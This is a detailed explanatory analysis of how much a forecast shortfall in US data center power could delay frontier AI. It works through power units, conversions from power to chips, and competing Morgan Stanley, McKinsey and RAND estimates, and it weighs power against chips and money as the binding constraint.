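# How long a US power shortfall would delay frontier AI

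## From electricity to AI training: the quantities involved

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips that together can draw as much electricity as a city. By 2028 or 2030, US data centers may need more electricity than the grid and their on-site power plants can supply. A power shortfall is the gap between the power that forecasters expect data centers to need by some date and the power they expect to be available. A large shortfall would leave fewer chips running and less computing for training new models, so AI would presumably reach any given level of ability later. The central question is how much later, and plausible answers range from a few months to several years. AI companies have also warned that energy could be the reason the US loses the AI race to China, according to *What you need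 to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

Estimating the delay from a power shortfall requires converting gigawatts into chips, chips into computation, and computation into AI capabilities. This section defines the units first because published figures often mix them.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity or a plant produces it, and it is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is the total used or produced over time. A generator running at one megawatt for an hour produces one megawatt-hour, and at half that output it produces half a megawatt-hour (US Energy Information Administration, or EIA, *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*). Yearly totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh),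 each a thousand gigawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW adds up to 8.76 TWh, and dividing a yearly total in TWh by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts.

Power capacity is the ceiling on the rate, and the average can lie far below it. EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* puts the capacity of the country's utility-scale plants at about 1,281 GW at the end of 2025. Those plants generated 4,429 TWh that year, which works out to an average of 506 GW, or 40% of capacity. It would be a mistake to think of the other 60% as available to data centers. Some plants run only when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak, and solar panels produce nothing at night. (A higher total also circulates. Tillmann (2026), in *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update*, counts about 1,370 GW, largely because that figure uses the manufacturers'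 ratings, while the EIA normally reports what plants can deliver in summer.)

US developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar made up 51% of the planned additions, batteries 28% and wind 14%, so they could not supply data centers with anything close to 86 GW around the clock.

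Data centers also draw less power on average than their grid connections allow. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, projects that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. It calculates that the same data centers would need grid connections totaling 148 GW, because operators currently use only about half of the connection capacity they request and keep the rest for redundancy and maintenance.

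Electricity use also depends on how hard the chips work. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 servers training AI models will run at 80% of their maximum computing intensity, and servers answering users' requests at 20%. In one variant, they raise the 20% to 30% and assume that the servers answering requests draw more power when idle. Electricity use then rises by a fifth, to 782 TWh, with no additional servers and no need for larger grid connections. A shortfall stated in gigawatts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the forecaster counted connection capacity or average power use.

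### From the grid connection to the chip

Not all the power that enters a data center reaches a computer. IT power is the part that does; the rest goes to cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, relates the two by a simple formula:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

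Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless there is evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for all others.

AI chips use only part of the IT power, because the servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking gear. For a recent Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.74 watts of IT power per watt of AI chip power. At that ratio, a site with 1 GW of total facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has about 714 MW of IT power, of which about 410 MW goes to the AI chips. With a PUE of 1.2, the chips get about 480 MW. The 410 MW result agrees with a separate finding, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, account for about 40% of the power in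 AI data centers.

A site's reported size therefore depends on where along this path its power is measured. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the largest operating site in November 2026, with an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power. With the usual overhead factor of 1.2, that would be over 1.2 GW at the grid connection, compared with an average draw of about 0.8 GW for the city of San Diego. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, ranked first in September but second in November, at 946 MW. Their order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects a fifth of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

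More power does not always mean more computing, because chips differ in how many calculations they perform per watt, and newer ones generally perform more. New Carlisle has more power capacity than Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 is the largest site by computing capacity in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing has doubled every seven months. These rates equal yearly growth of 2.3-fold for power and 3.3-fold for computing. Their ratio, about 1.4, fits Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. A site whose power supply has stopped growing can therefore keep adding computing capacity if its owner replaces old chips with new ones, though much more slowly than if its power were also growing.

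### How much electricity AI uses now

No one measures AI's total power use directly. To estimate its power capacity, Epoch AI took the rated power of the AI chips that the five largest manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 and multiplied it by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The result is about 30 GW worldwide, close to the peak demand of New York State. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every chip runs at full load at the same time. Some of these chips are outside the United States, but even all of them together would equal little more than 2% of US generating capacity.

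Measured electricity use is easier to find for data centers as a whole, including those that only store files or serve web pages. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. AI alone uses a few percent of US electricity, according to Ostrovsky, compared with 8% for lighting and 12% for air conditioning.

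These shares are small, but people worry about how fast electricity use is growing. The IEA reports that electricity use rose 50% in 2025 at data centers built for AI and 17% at all data centers. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. Ostrovsky calculates that if the trend lasts, US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030. By comparison, all of American industry consumed an average of 120 GW in 2025.

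### Computing and capability

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. It relates to a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, as energy relates to power: the speed is a rate, and the training compute is what has accumulated by the end. A company with half the chips can therefore still perform the same training, in twice the time. (Later sections give the formula that links watts, chips and FLOP.)

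A frontier training run, the training of a model at or near the largest scale of its time, now takes around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic calculations. If everyone on Earth did one every second, Ostrovsky notes, it would take about 400 million years. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates (OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs took less than a quarter of the spending on computing for research and development. Most of the rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

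A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithmic progress, which is the development of methods that get more out of each FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. A power shortage directly reduces training compute. It may also slow algorithmic progress, but that effect is harder to determine, and the length of the delay depends a good deal on it.

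A common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluator METR, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and records their times. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's working time, not the model's, which is usually much shorter. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not extend to all two-hour work.

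Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It is the milestone people care about most, but it is also the hardest to measure.

### Five questions between a shortfall and a delay

Here, "delay" means how much later a milestone is reached with the shortfall than without it. Estimating the delay takes five steps, and a small result at any step makes the final estimate small.

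1. How much power is missing? Demand alone is hard to pin down: the full range that Smith and colleagues give for US data centers in 2030 runs from 521 to 843 TWh.
2. Is power what limits the buildout? A binding constraint is the input whose scarcity sets the pace, so that more of any other input would not help. Power has competitors for that role. The IEA describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a vital part of AI chips, that it expects to last at least through 2027, and it notes that data center investment has outgrown what companies can pay from their own balance sheets. If chips or money would have run out first, the missing power costs nothing.
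3. How much computing is lost? Some sites may open late rather than never, and an owner short of power can switch off the oldest and least efficient chips first, which saves more power than it costs in computing.
4. How much of that loss reaches frontier training and research? The same chips also answer users' requests. A developer could protect its next model by serving fewer customers, at a price in revenue.
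5. How much later does a milestone then come? This depends on how strongly progress responds to computing, and on how fast everything else is moving in the meantime.

### Why months and years are different answers

METR's latest measurements give a sense of how much more AI capabilities could change during a long delay than a short one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace held, the horizon would reach about 86 hours in six months. In two years it would reach some 2,700 hours, more than a person works in a year, though this figure is only a rough illustration because it assumes nearly seven more doublings.

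A delay of a few months would give people preparing for transformative AI time to run another round of safety tests or better secure a computer network. It would rarely give a legislature enough time to draft and pass a law and staff an agency to enforce it. A delay of several years would, and it would also leave time for research on controlling AI systems that has barely started. A shortfall alone may not last that long, though. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, so companies would have time to look for ways around the shortfall.

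The delay caused by a given loss of progress also depends on how fast AI is advancing. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate of twice as fast is right, a shortfall that wipes out a year's worth of progress at the old pace would cause a delay of only six months, as long as the new pace does not itself depend on the missing chips.

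Research progress may well depend on the supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that research has already sped up about twofold without running short of computing, which rules out the strongest claims that such shortages hold research back. Davidson still thinks computing could become a bottleneck somewhat later, once AI systems supply plenty of research labor and experiments have to wait for chips. If so, a power shortfall around 2028 or 2030 could arrive just when computing is limiting research, and delay frontier AI by more than the halved figure suggests.

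## What forecasts of a US power shortfall count

Forecasts of the US power shortfall can differ a hundredfold even when they come from one forecaster. In June 2026, calculations by the investment bank Morgan Stanley showed a shortfall of about 1 GW in one case and about 122 GW in another, according to *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026), an anonymous newsletter that worked from the bank's spreadsheet. The 1 GW figure covers 2026 to 2028 and assumes that developers find plenty of power without waiting for ordinary grid connections, while the 122 GW figure covers 2026 to 2030 and assumes that they find no such power.

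A power shortfall is forecast demand minus forecast supply. The comparison is valid only if both figures cover the same data centers and period and are measured at the same point, such as the grid connection or the IT equipment. The forecaster also has to decide which future power sources to count as available. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from these choices.

### Morgan Stanley's estimate, step by step

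Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Behind the AI Boom* (2025) lists the steps in Morgan Stanley's November 2025 estimate. US data centers would need about 69 GW by 2028. Projects under construction covered about 10 GW, and the existing grid could supply another 15 GW. The remaining 44 GW had no source of power yet.

The 69 GW is almost certainly new demand for 2025 to 2028, although Wallstreetcn calls it total demand. *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) describes the shortfall as cumulative over those years. Morgan Stanley also subtracts nothing for data centers already running, which drew an average of 22 GW in 2024 by Berkeley Lab's estimate.

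The bank then considered what it calls "time-to-power solutions", which shorten the wait between deciding to build a data center and having electricity to run it. Gas turbines could supply 15 to 20 GW, fuel cells from Bloom Energy 5 to 8 GW, and direct deals with nuclear plants 5 to 15 GW. Converted Bitcoin-mining sites, which already have grid connections, could supply 10 to 15 GW.

According to Wallstreetcn, carrying out all of these would reduce the gap to 13 GW. But the ranges add up to between 35 and 58 GW, so complete success would leave anything from a 9 GW gap to a 14 GW surplus. The bank probably discounted each source for the chance that it fails. Waggs gives the probabilities in the June 2026 version as 75% for the nuclear deals and 90% for everything else. Applied to the November ranges, those probabilities give 31 GW at the low end, which leaves a 13 GW gap, and 50 GW at the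 high end, which leaves a 6 GW surplus. The 13 GW figure therefore looks like the pessimistic end of a range. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) supports this reading. It quotes the bank's analysts warning of a shortfall of "as much as 20%", and 13 GW is 19% of 69 GW.

### Gaps before and after workarounds

Morgan Stanley has revised both gaps several times, and news reports often quote one without the other. At first, only the demand estimate changed. The bank attributed its December 2025 increase to higher estimates of chip sales, and Aigazine, a minor news site, reports the same 10 GW and 15 GW of supply as before. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) reports a further increase.

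Fortune (2026) reported a range in March for the gap that remains after workarounds. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Sees a 33-GW AI Power Shortfall* and EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* later gave much higher figures. *海外研选* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社), gives the steps for 2029.

| Date of forecast | Period | New demand (GW) | Gap before workarounds (GW) | Gap after workarounds (GW) | Reported by |
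|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | 2025–28 | 69 | 44 | 13 | Wallstreetcn |
| Dec 2025 | 2025–28 | 72 | 47 | not given | Aigazine |
| Feb 2026 | to 2028 | 74 | 49 | not given | Morgan Stanley |
| Mar 2026 | to 2028 | not given | not given | 9–18 | Fortune |
| Jun 2026 | 2026–28 | 68 | 38 | 1–11 | Waggs |
| Sep 2026 | to 2028 | not given | not given | 33 | Insider Monkey |
| Oct 2026 | to 2028 | about 94 (implied) | not given | 32 | EconoTimes |
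| Oct 2026 | 2026–29 | 160 | 102 (calculated) | 76.5 | 财联社 |

The June calculation starts in 2026 instead of 2025 and so leaves out a year of growth, which means the fall from 49 to 38 GW does not show that the shortage eased. The Motley Fool (2026) reported the same calculation in August as 68 GW of demand, minus 15 GW under construction and 15 GW of grid capacity.

The forecast shortfall after workarounds rose from at most 11 GW in June to over 30 GW in the autumn, and this rise is harder to dismiss. Higher demand seems to explain much of it. EconoTimes reports that the 32 GW gap equals 34% of developers' needs, which implies demand of about 94 GW by 2028.

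The estimate for 2029 also counts supply more strictly. In 2025 the bank counted turbines and fuel cells that developers were likely to obtain, but now it counts mainly those already purchased. It starts with 160 GW of new demand and subtracts 21.8 GW for projects under construction with grid connections, 36.2 GW of additional room on the grid, 22.8 GW of on-site generating equipment that suppliers have already bought, and 2.8 GW of nuclear power, weighted by probability. The remaining 76.5 GW therefore includes power that developers may well buy later.

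The bank expects on-site equipment to fill most of that gap, and it presents the gap as part of a $240 billion market for such equipment. It forecasts that the worldwide supply of turbines, engines and fuel cells will be enough for data centers in 2027 and 2028, but will fall short by about 15 GW in 2029 and 29 GW in 2030. On these numbers, a gap in 2028 would be easier to close than a later one.

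Morgan Stanley has a financial interest in the subject. In an early report on AI's power use, the bank disclosed that it does business, and seeks more, with companies its research covers (Morgan Stanley, 2024). The report also had a chapter on stocks that stood to gain from AI's power demand. A large power gap makes those companies more attractive to investors. This interest is a reason to check the estimate's assumptions, though it does not make the estimate wrong.

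### AI and all data centers

Other forecasters mostly publish demand alone. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, put the power capacity of US AI data centers at 5 GW in August 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. Estimates from chip deliveries, company spending and data center records gave broadly similar results. These projections show how much power AI companies would want if trends continued. Epoch AI notes that its related forecasts for individual training runs do not model limits on power supply in detail. Its newer extrapolation for all US AI data centers is 100 GW by 2030, about twice the earlier projection.

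Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projects 50 GW two years sooner, in 2028. The company compared several outside forecasts, including the research firm SemiAnalysis's forecast of 56 GW for AI computing equipment in the United States. It also estimated from its own plans that a handful of companies would need 20 to 25 GW in total for frontier training, and that answering users' requests would take roughly as much or more. The 50 GW figure is partly a target, because Anthropic describes it as what the country needs to sustain its lead in AI, in a paper that asks the government for faster permits.

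Forecasts for all data centers are much larger. S&P Global's 451 Research group estimates that US data centers took 64.4 GW from the grid in 2025 and will take 183.2 GW by 2030 (*Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets*, 2026). These totals include ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining. A year earlier, the group had forecast 117.1 GW for 2030. The revision added 66 GW, more than Morgan Stanley's entire 2025 gap. The group's earlier forecast for 2025, 58 GW, was also too low.

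McKinsey's *Powering AI* forecasts 121 GW of IT power for all data centers in 2030. It treats 84 GW of new IT load as equal to about 120 GW of new total power, and at that ratio its 121 GW becomes about 173 GW of total power. This conversion removes most of the apparent disagreement with 451 Research.

Mixing AI with all data centers can also distort the calculated shortfall. According to Waggs, Morgan Stanley calculates demand from sales of AI chips. But cloud providers and factories also want the 15 GW of spare grid access. If they take some of it, the gap for AI is larger than the bank's figure.

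McKinsey also calculates a gap, a nationwide shortage of power plants that reaches 30 to 55 GW by 2030. The grid has about 40 GW of spare capacity that operators can call on when needed, and companies have committed to build another 100 GW. Retirements of old coal and gas plants should remove 50 to 75 GW, and demand should grow by about 120 GW. Morgan Stanley's gap concerns a separate problem, whether data centers can get access to power. A region may have enough power plants but no free line to a new site, or a site may have a connection in a region with too few plants.

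### Requested and built capacity

Requests for grid connections are a poor measure of demand. *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 474 GW of pending requests in Texas alone, about 90% of them tied to data centers. The total is over a third of US generating capacity.

Most of these projects will never be built. McKinsey finds that requests nationwide total nine times the new data center demand it considers credible for 2030. Developers file several requests for one project to see which site gets power first, and some hope to get a connection and then sell the project to someone who can afford to build it. Even the projects under contract or likely to go ahead within a year total twice McKinsey's forecast.

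After American Electric Power Ohio introduced special rates and terms for large customers, their requests for power fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. A shortfall calculated from those requests would have shrunk by about 24 GW even though no one had built any power plants.

Announced supply can disappear in the same way. Morgan Stanley counted only 75% of the 19.8 GW it found under construction in June, or about 15 GW. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines developers are counting on.

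### Peak-hour and year-round scarcity

Grid operators plan for peak demand, so they can forecast a serious shortfall even if a grid has ample power for most of the year and runs short only on the hottest afternoons. The bank Citi distinguishes the total volume of data center demand from the ability to deliver power when customers need it. S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026) reports projections of a shortfall of dozens of gigawatts within ten years at some of the largest US grids.

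A power shortfall limited to peak hours reduces computing far less than one that lasts all year. A data center that lacks 1 GW during the 100 most strained hours of the year is missing 0.1 TWh. Even if it shut down completely for those hours, it would lose about 1% of its yearly computing. If it lacks 1 GW all year, it is missing 8.76 TWh. A forecaster who looks only at the peak would report both cases as a 1 GW shortfall. McKinsey cautions that data centers have shown little willingness to cut back at peak times, partly because computing is worth far more to them than the electricity costs. Data centers could use batteries or backup generators instead.

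Part of the most optimistic supply estimate depends on such measures. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that policy reforms could unlock 92 to 297 GW by 2030. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, divides the total as follows:

- Faster connections, including new plants that share the connections of existing ones: 65 to 130 GW.
- Faster permits: 16 to 54 GW.
- Better use of existing transmission lines: up to about 7 GW.
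- Backup and on-site generators, largely for use when the grid is under strain: 11 to 106 GW.

Without the backup and on-site generators, the range is 81 to 191 GW. Even 81 GW would exceed Morgan Stanley's gap for 2029, but the extra power would also serve other customers and might not be available where data centers need it. RAND estimated what reforms could achieve if policymakers acted quickly on several problems at once, so it would be wrong to subtract the full amount from a forecast gap.

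### Why a difference in growth rates is not a shortfall

According to the insurance broker Howden, cited in Arshad's November 2026 article, the power supplied to data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while the capacity of the US grid has grown by 2%. These rates alone don't show whether there will be a shortfall, because they apply to quantities of very different sizes.

Data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, or roughly 64 GW of 1,281 GW. A 19% increase in their use would add 12 GW, while a 2% increase in total capacity would add 26 GW, more than twice as much. Data centers could still run short, because much of the new capacity would be solar panels and batteries, and other customers would need some of it. Showing that they would run short requires an estimate of usable supply.

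If both growth rates continued, the problem would become harder. Data center demand would pass 10.5% of grid capacity around 2030, and after that it would grow by more gigawatts each year than grid capacity would.

Howden also estimates that, to stay at 5% of grid capacity through 2030, data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from off-grid sources. The firm considers this unlikely. This figure does measure a gap, but only relative to the 5% ceiling Howden chose for the calculation. Grid operators have no obligation to keep data centers at that share.

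### When a gap would leave chips without power

Morgan Stanley bases its demand figure on a forecast of AI chip sales. As Waggs describes the June 2026 model, the bank divides the number of chips that manufacturers are expected to ship each year by eight to get the number of servers. It multiplies this by each server's maximum rated power, such as 8,419 watts for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, then adds 10% for storage and more for cooling. It assigns about 60% of the worldwide total to the United States.

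The gap is therefore a mismatch between plans to sell chips and plans to supply power. The two cannot both come true as written, but either could change. Developers could find more power, or buyers could order fewer chips or install them abroad. EconoTimes reports that the bank warned that customers without power might store chips, delay deliveries or cancel orders. The consulting firm Deloitte also thinks chip sales in 2027 and 2028 could differ sharply from expectations, and lists power among the reasons.

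Small changes in the sales plan can erase the gap that remains after workarounds. If the United States received 50% of the chips, the share that Epoch AI assumes, demand in the June model would fall by about 11 GW, which equals the whole remaining gap in the bank's pessimistic case. A 20% cut in shipments would lower demand by 13.5 GW. Waggs also lists no step that subtracts the power owners free up by switching off old chips.

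The forecast gap would leave chips without power only if several things happened together. Manufacturers would have to produce the chips on schedule, and customers would have to pay for them and send the expected share to US sites. The workarounds would have to fall short, and owners would have to have no old chips they could replace. The shortage would have to last for most of the year. Buyers would also have to miss the problem until it was too late to change their orders. This last condition is hard to meet. Waggs puts the wait for chips at 12 months and the wait for transmission lines at five to seven years, so a company would usually know that a site had no power before it ordered the chips.

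Owners also have strong reasons to avoid idle chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that getting power a year earlier saves about $4,500 per kilowatt in idle computing, or $4.5 billion for a 1 GW site. At that price, a developer can afford electricity from fuel cells at $131 per megawatt-hour even though grid power costs $89. (How fast such equipment can arrive is the subject of a later section.)

A power shortfall is therefore unlikely to leave warehouses full of unused chips for long. Computing could still fall short of plans if companies order fewer chips or open data centers late. A chip that is never ordered sets back AI progress as much as an idle one, provided that a factory could have made it and a customer could have paid for it. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity* reported in November 2026 that the bank expected only about 5 GW of planned capacity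 to slip to 2029, less than a sixth of the 32 GW gap it had forecast for 2028.

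## Whether power, chips or money limits the buildout

A power shortfall delays AI only to the extent that power is scarcer than everything else a data center needs. Suppose that by some date companies can get chips for 10 GW of data centers, power for 8 GW and money for 12 GW. They can run only 8 GW, because power is the limit. Each extra gigawatt of power would let them run another gigawatt of chips, up to 10 GW, when they would have no more chips to run.

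running capacity = the smallest of chips, power and money

capacity lost to power = (the smaller of chips and money) − power, or zero if that is negative

In the example, the lack of power reduces the companies' buildout by 2 GW. A forecaster who had expected them to want 15 GW would have published a shortfall of 7 GW, but the companies could not have built the other 5 GW even with enough power.

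Usable capacity can be even lower than national totals indicate, because one company may lack power while another lacks chips. Suppose one company has chips for 6 GW and power for 3 GW, while another has chips for 4 GW and power for 5 GW. Together they have chips for 10 GW and power for 8 GW, but they can run only 7 GW unless the first company rents the second one's spare space. Something like this has happened in 2026, with Amazon short of power and Google short of its own chips.

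### The case that power binds

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that power limits the buildout. Its argument, in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, rests on four premises: demand is large, the grid has no slack, new supply is slow, and companies already own chips they cannot run.

CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data indicating that more than 80 GW of US data center capacity could open by 2030. Few forecasters would now call that too high.

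The premise that the grid has slack is more doubtful. US generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2024, but much of the growth was wind and solar that replaced coal. CSIS weights each type of plant by the share of its capacity that PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts on at peak demand. The share is 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Weighted this way, US capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. CSIS concludes that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable capacity in the same region. That follows only if the data centers must draw full power from the grid during the few hours of peak demand.

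New power is slow to arrive for anyone who wants an ordinary grid connection. CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, and it expected a gas plant with turbines ordered in 2025 to start no earlier than about 2030.

As evidence for the last premise, CSIS says that developers care more about how soon they can get power than about price or land, and that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. It also cites xAI, which rented truck-mounted gas generators for its Memphis site because the grid was too slow. This example partly undermines the argument, because xAI needed only money to avoid the delay.

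Company leaders have made similar statements in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April that its cloud business, AWS, could be growing faster if it had more power, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Is Leaving Revenue on the Table Due to Power Shortages*. The heads of the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom have both said power is harder to secure than chips or memory, according to 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Chip sellers have some reason to blame power, since they would otherwise have to blame their own deliveries. Jassy's statement carries more weight because it admits to lost sales.

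### Why the price of power hardly matters

The case against power as the limit is that companies can afford to pay more for it. In frontier data centers, chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). If a company spends $10 on chips for every $1 on power, tripling the price of power raises the combined bill from $11 to $13, or by 18%. Epoch AI reasons that companies willing to spend that much on chips will pay extra for the power to run them.

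Other figures support this. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building, networking and electricity. Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, that doubling the price of power would raise the cost to about $1.50. At the time, AI companies were renting H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour.

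The margin is even wider when the cost of power is compared with rents. Patel said in an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that a megawatt of AI computing rents for $10 million to $15 million a year. A steady megawatt of grid power costs $0.8 million a year at Morgan Stanley's price of $89 per megawatt-hour. The same power would cost $1.1 million from fuel cells at $131 per megawatt-hour, or $2.3 million if the grid price tripled. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 40% to each figure, but even the most expensive power would then cost no more than a third of the rent.

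The ten-to-one ratio varies, though. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the infrastructure that powers AI chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. At that ratio, tripling the infrastructure cost would raise the combined cost by 57%. The two estimates may cover different equipment, but the ratio also depends on chip prices. Patel puts energy at 10% to 15% of the cost of a computing cluster and thinks its share could reach 30% if Nvidia's profit margins shrank or companies switched to cheaper chips. At current rents, a company paying 57% more would probably still build, but it would think harder about where.

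### Being willing to pay and getting power on time

Even if companies can afford power, they may not have it by 2028. One company can nearly always get power sooner by outbidding the others, but the industry as a whole can get it sooner only if higher prices increase the supply in time.

Patel says that people who foresaw the energy shortage bought up places in gas turbine manufacturers' order books between 2023 and 2025, and now resell them at a large markup. When one AI company buys a place from another, this adds no turbines, but AI as a whole gains power if the turbine would have gone to a buyer outside AI. There is room for this, since US customers provide only 20% to 40% of the three big manufacturers' revenue, according to Epoch AI. High prices also make it worthwhile to run smaller, less efficient generators that a utility would reject. Expanding the turbine factories increases supply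 too, but takes longer.

Money has less effect on permits, transmission lines and trained workers. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that top electricians now earn $750,000. CSIS estimates that the US will need more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030 and that today's workforce can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas generation a year, according to 李. Even Patel, who is optimistic about power, calls labor a huge constraint. But a shortage of electricians slows the data center as well as its power plant. If the building will be a year late anyway, getting power a year late adds no further delay.

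Willingness to pay therefore rules out the price of power as the limit, but not the time it takes to supply it. Epoch AI accepts this and concludes that power problems will add months, not years, to construction. Morgan Stanley's October forecast of a 32 GW gap by 2028, even after counting about 19 GW of on-site turbines and engines and 6 GW of fuel cells, is consistent with a delay of several months to a year. The bank expects demand to grow by about 94 GW over three years, an average of 31 GW a year. If every site opened a year late, the gap at the end of 2028 would be about 31 GW, or larger if demand was growing faster by then.

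### Chips as the lasting limit

Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that by 2030 the largest developer could devote chips with the computing capacity of 100 million H100s to one training run. That was its central estimate, and the range was 20 million to 400 million, enough for training runs of 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Available power would allow 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, so Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chips did. The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse.

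The power estimate is also out of date. Epoch AI's central projection was that about 30 GW would be available to US AI data centers in 2030. In March, Patel estimated that the United States was adding about 20 GW of computing capacity in 2026 alone.

Patel thinks chips are the lasting limit. The podcast Latent Space, where he has also been a guest, gives his order of bottlenecks: the packaging that joins chips to their memory in 2023, data centers and power in 2024 and 2025, and chip factories from 2026 on. The packaging shortage eased because packaging is fairly simple and suppliers could expand it quickly. Chip factories take two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months.

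Chip supply is tight in 2026. Patel says that when Google asked the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for more chips, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for the year. AI companies used to gain capacity by taking it from phones and personal computers, but little is left to take because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Memory prices have risen so much that memory will account for 30% of the big technology companies' capital spending in 2026, according to Longport's summary of the interview.

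Further ahead, Patel expects the limit to be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It builds about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030. Patel converts machines into gigawatts as follows:

- One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips.
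- Each of those wafers goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year.
- One gigawatt a year therefore occupies about 3.5 machines.

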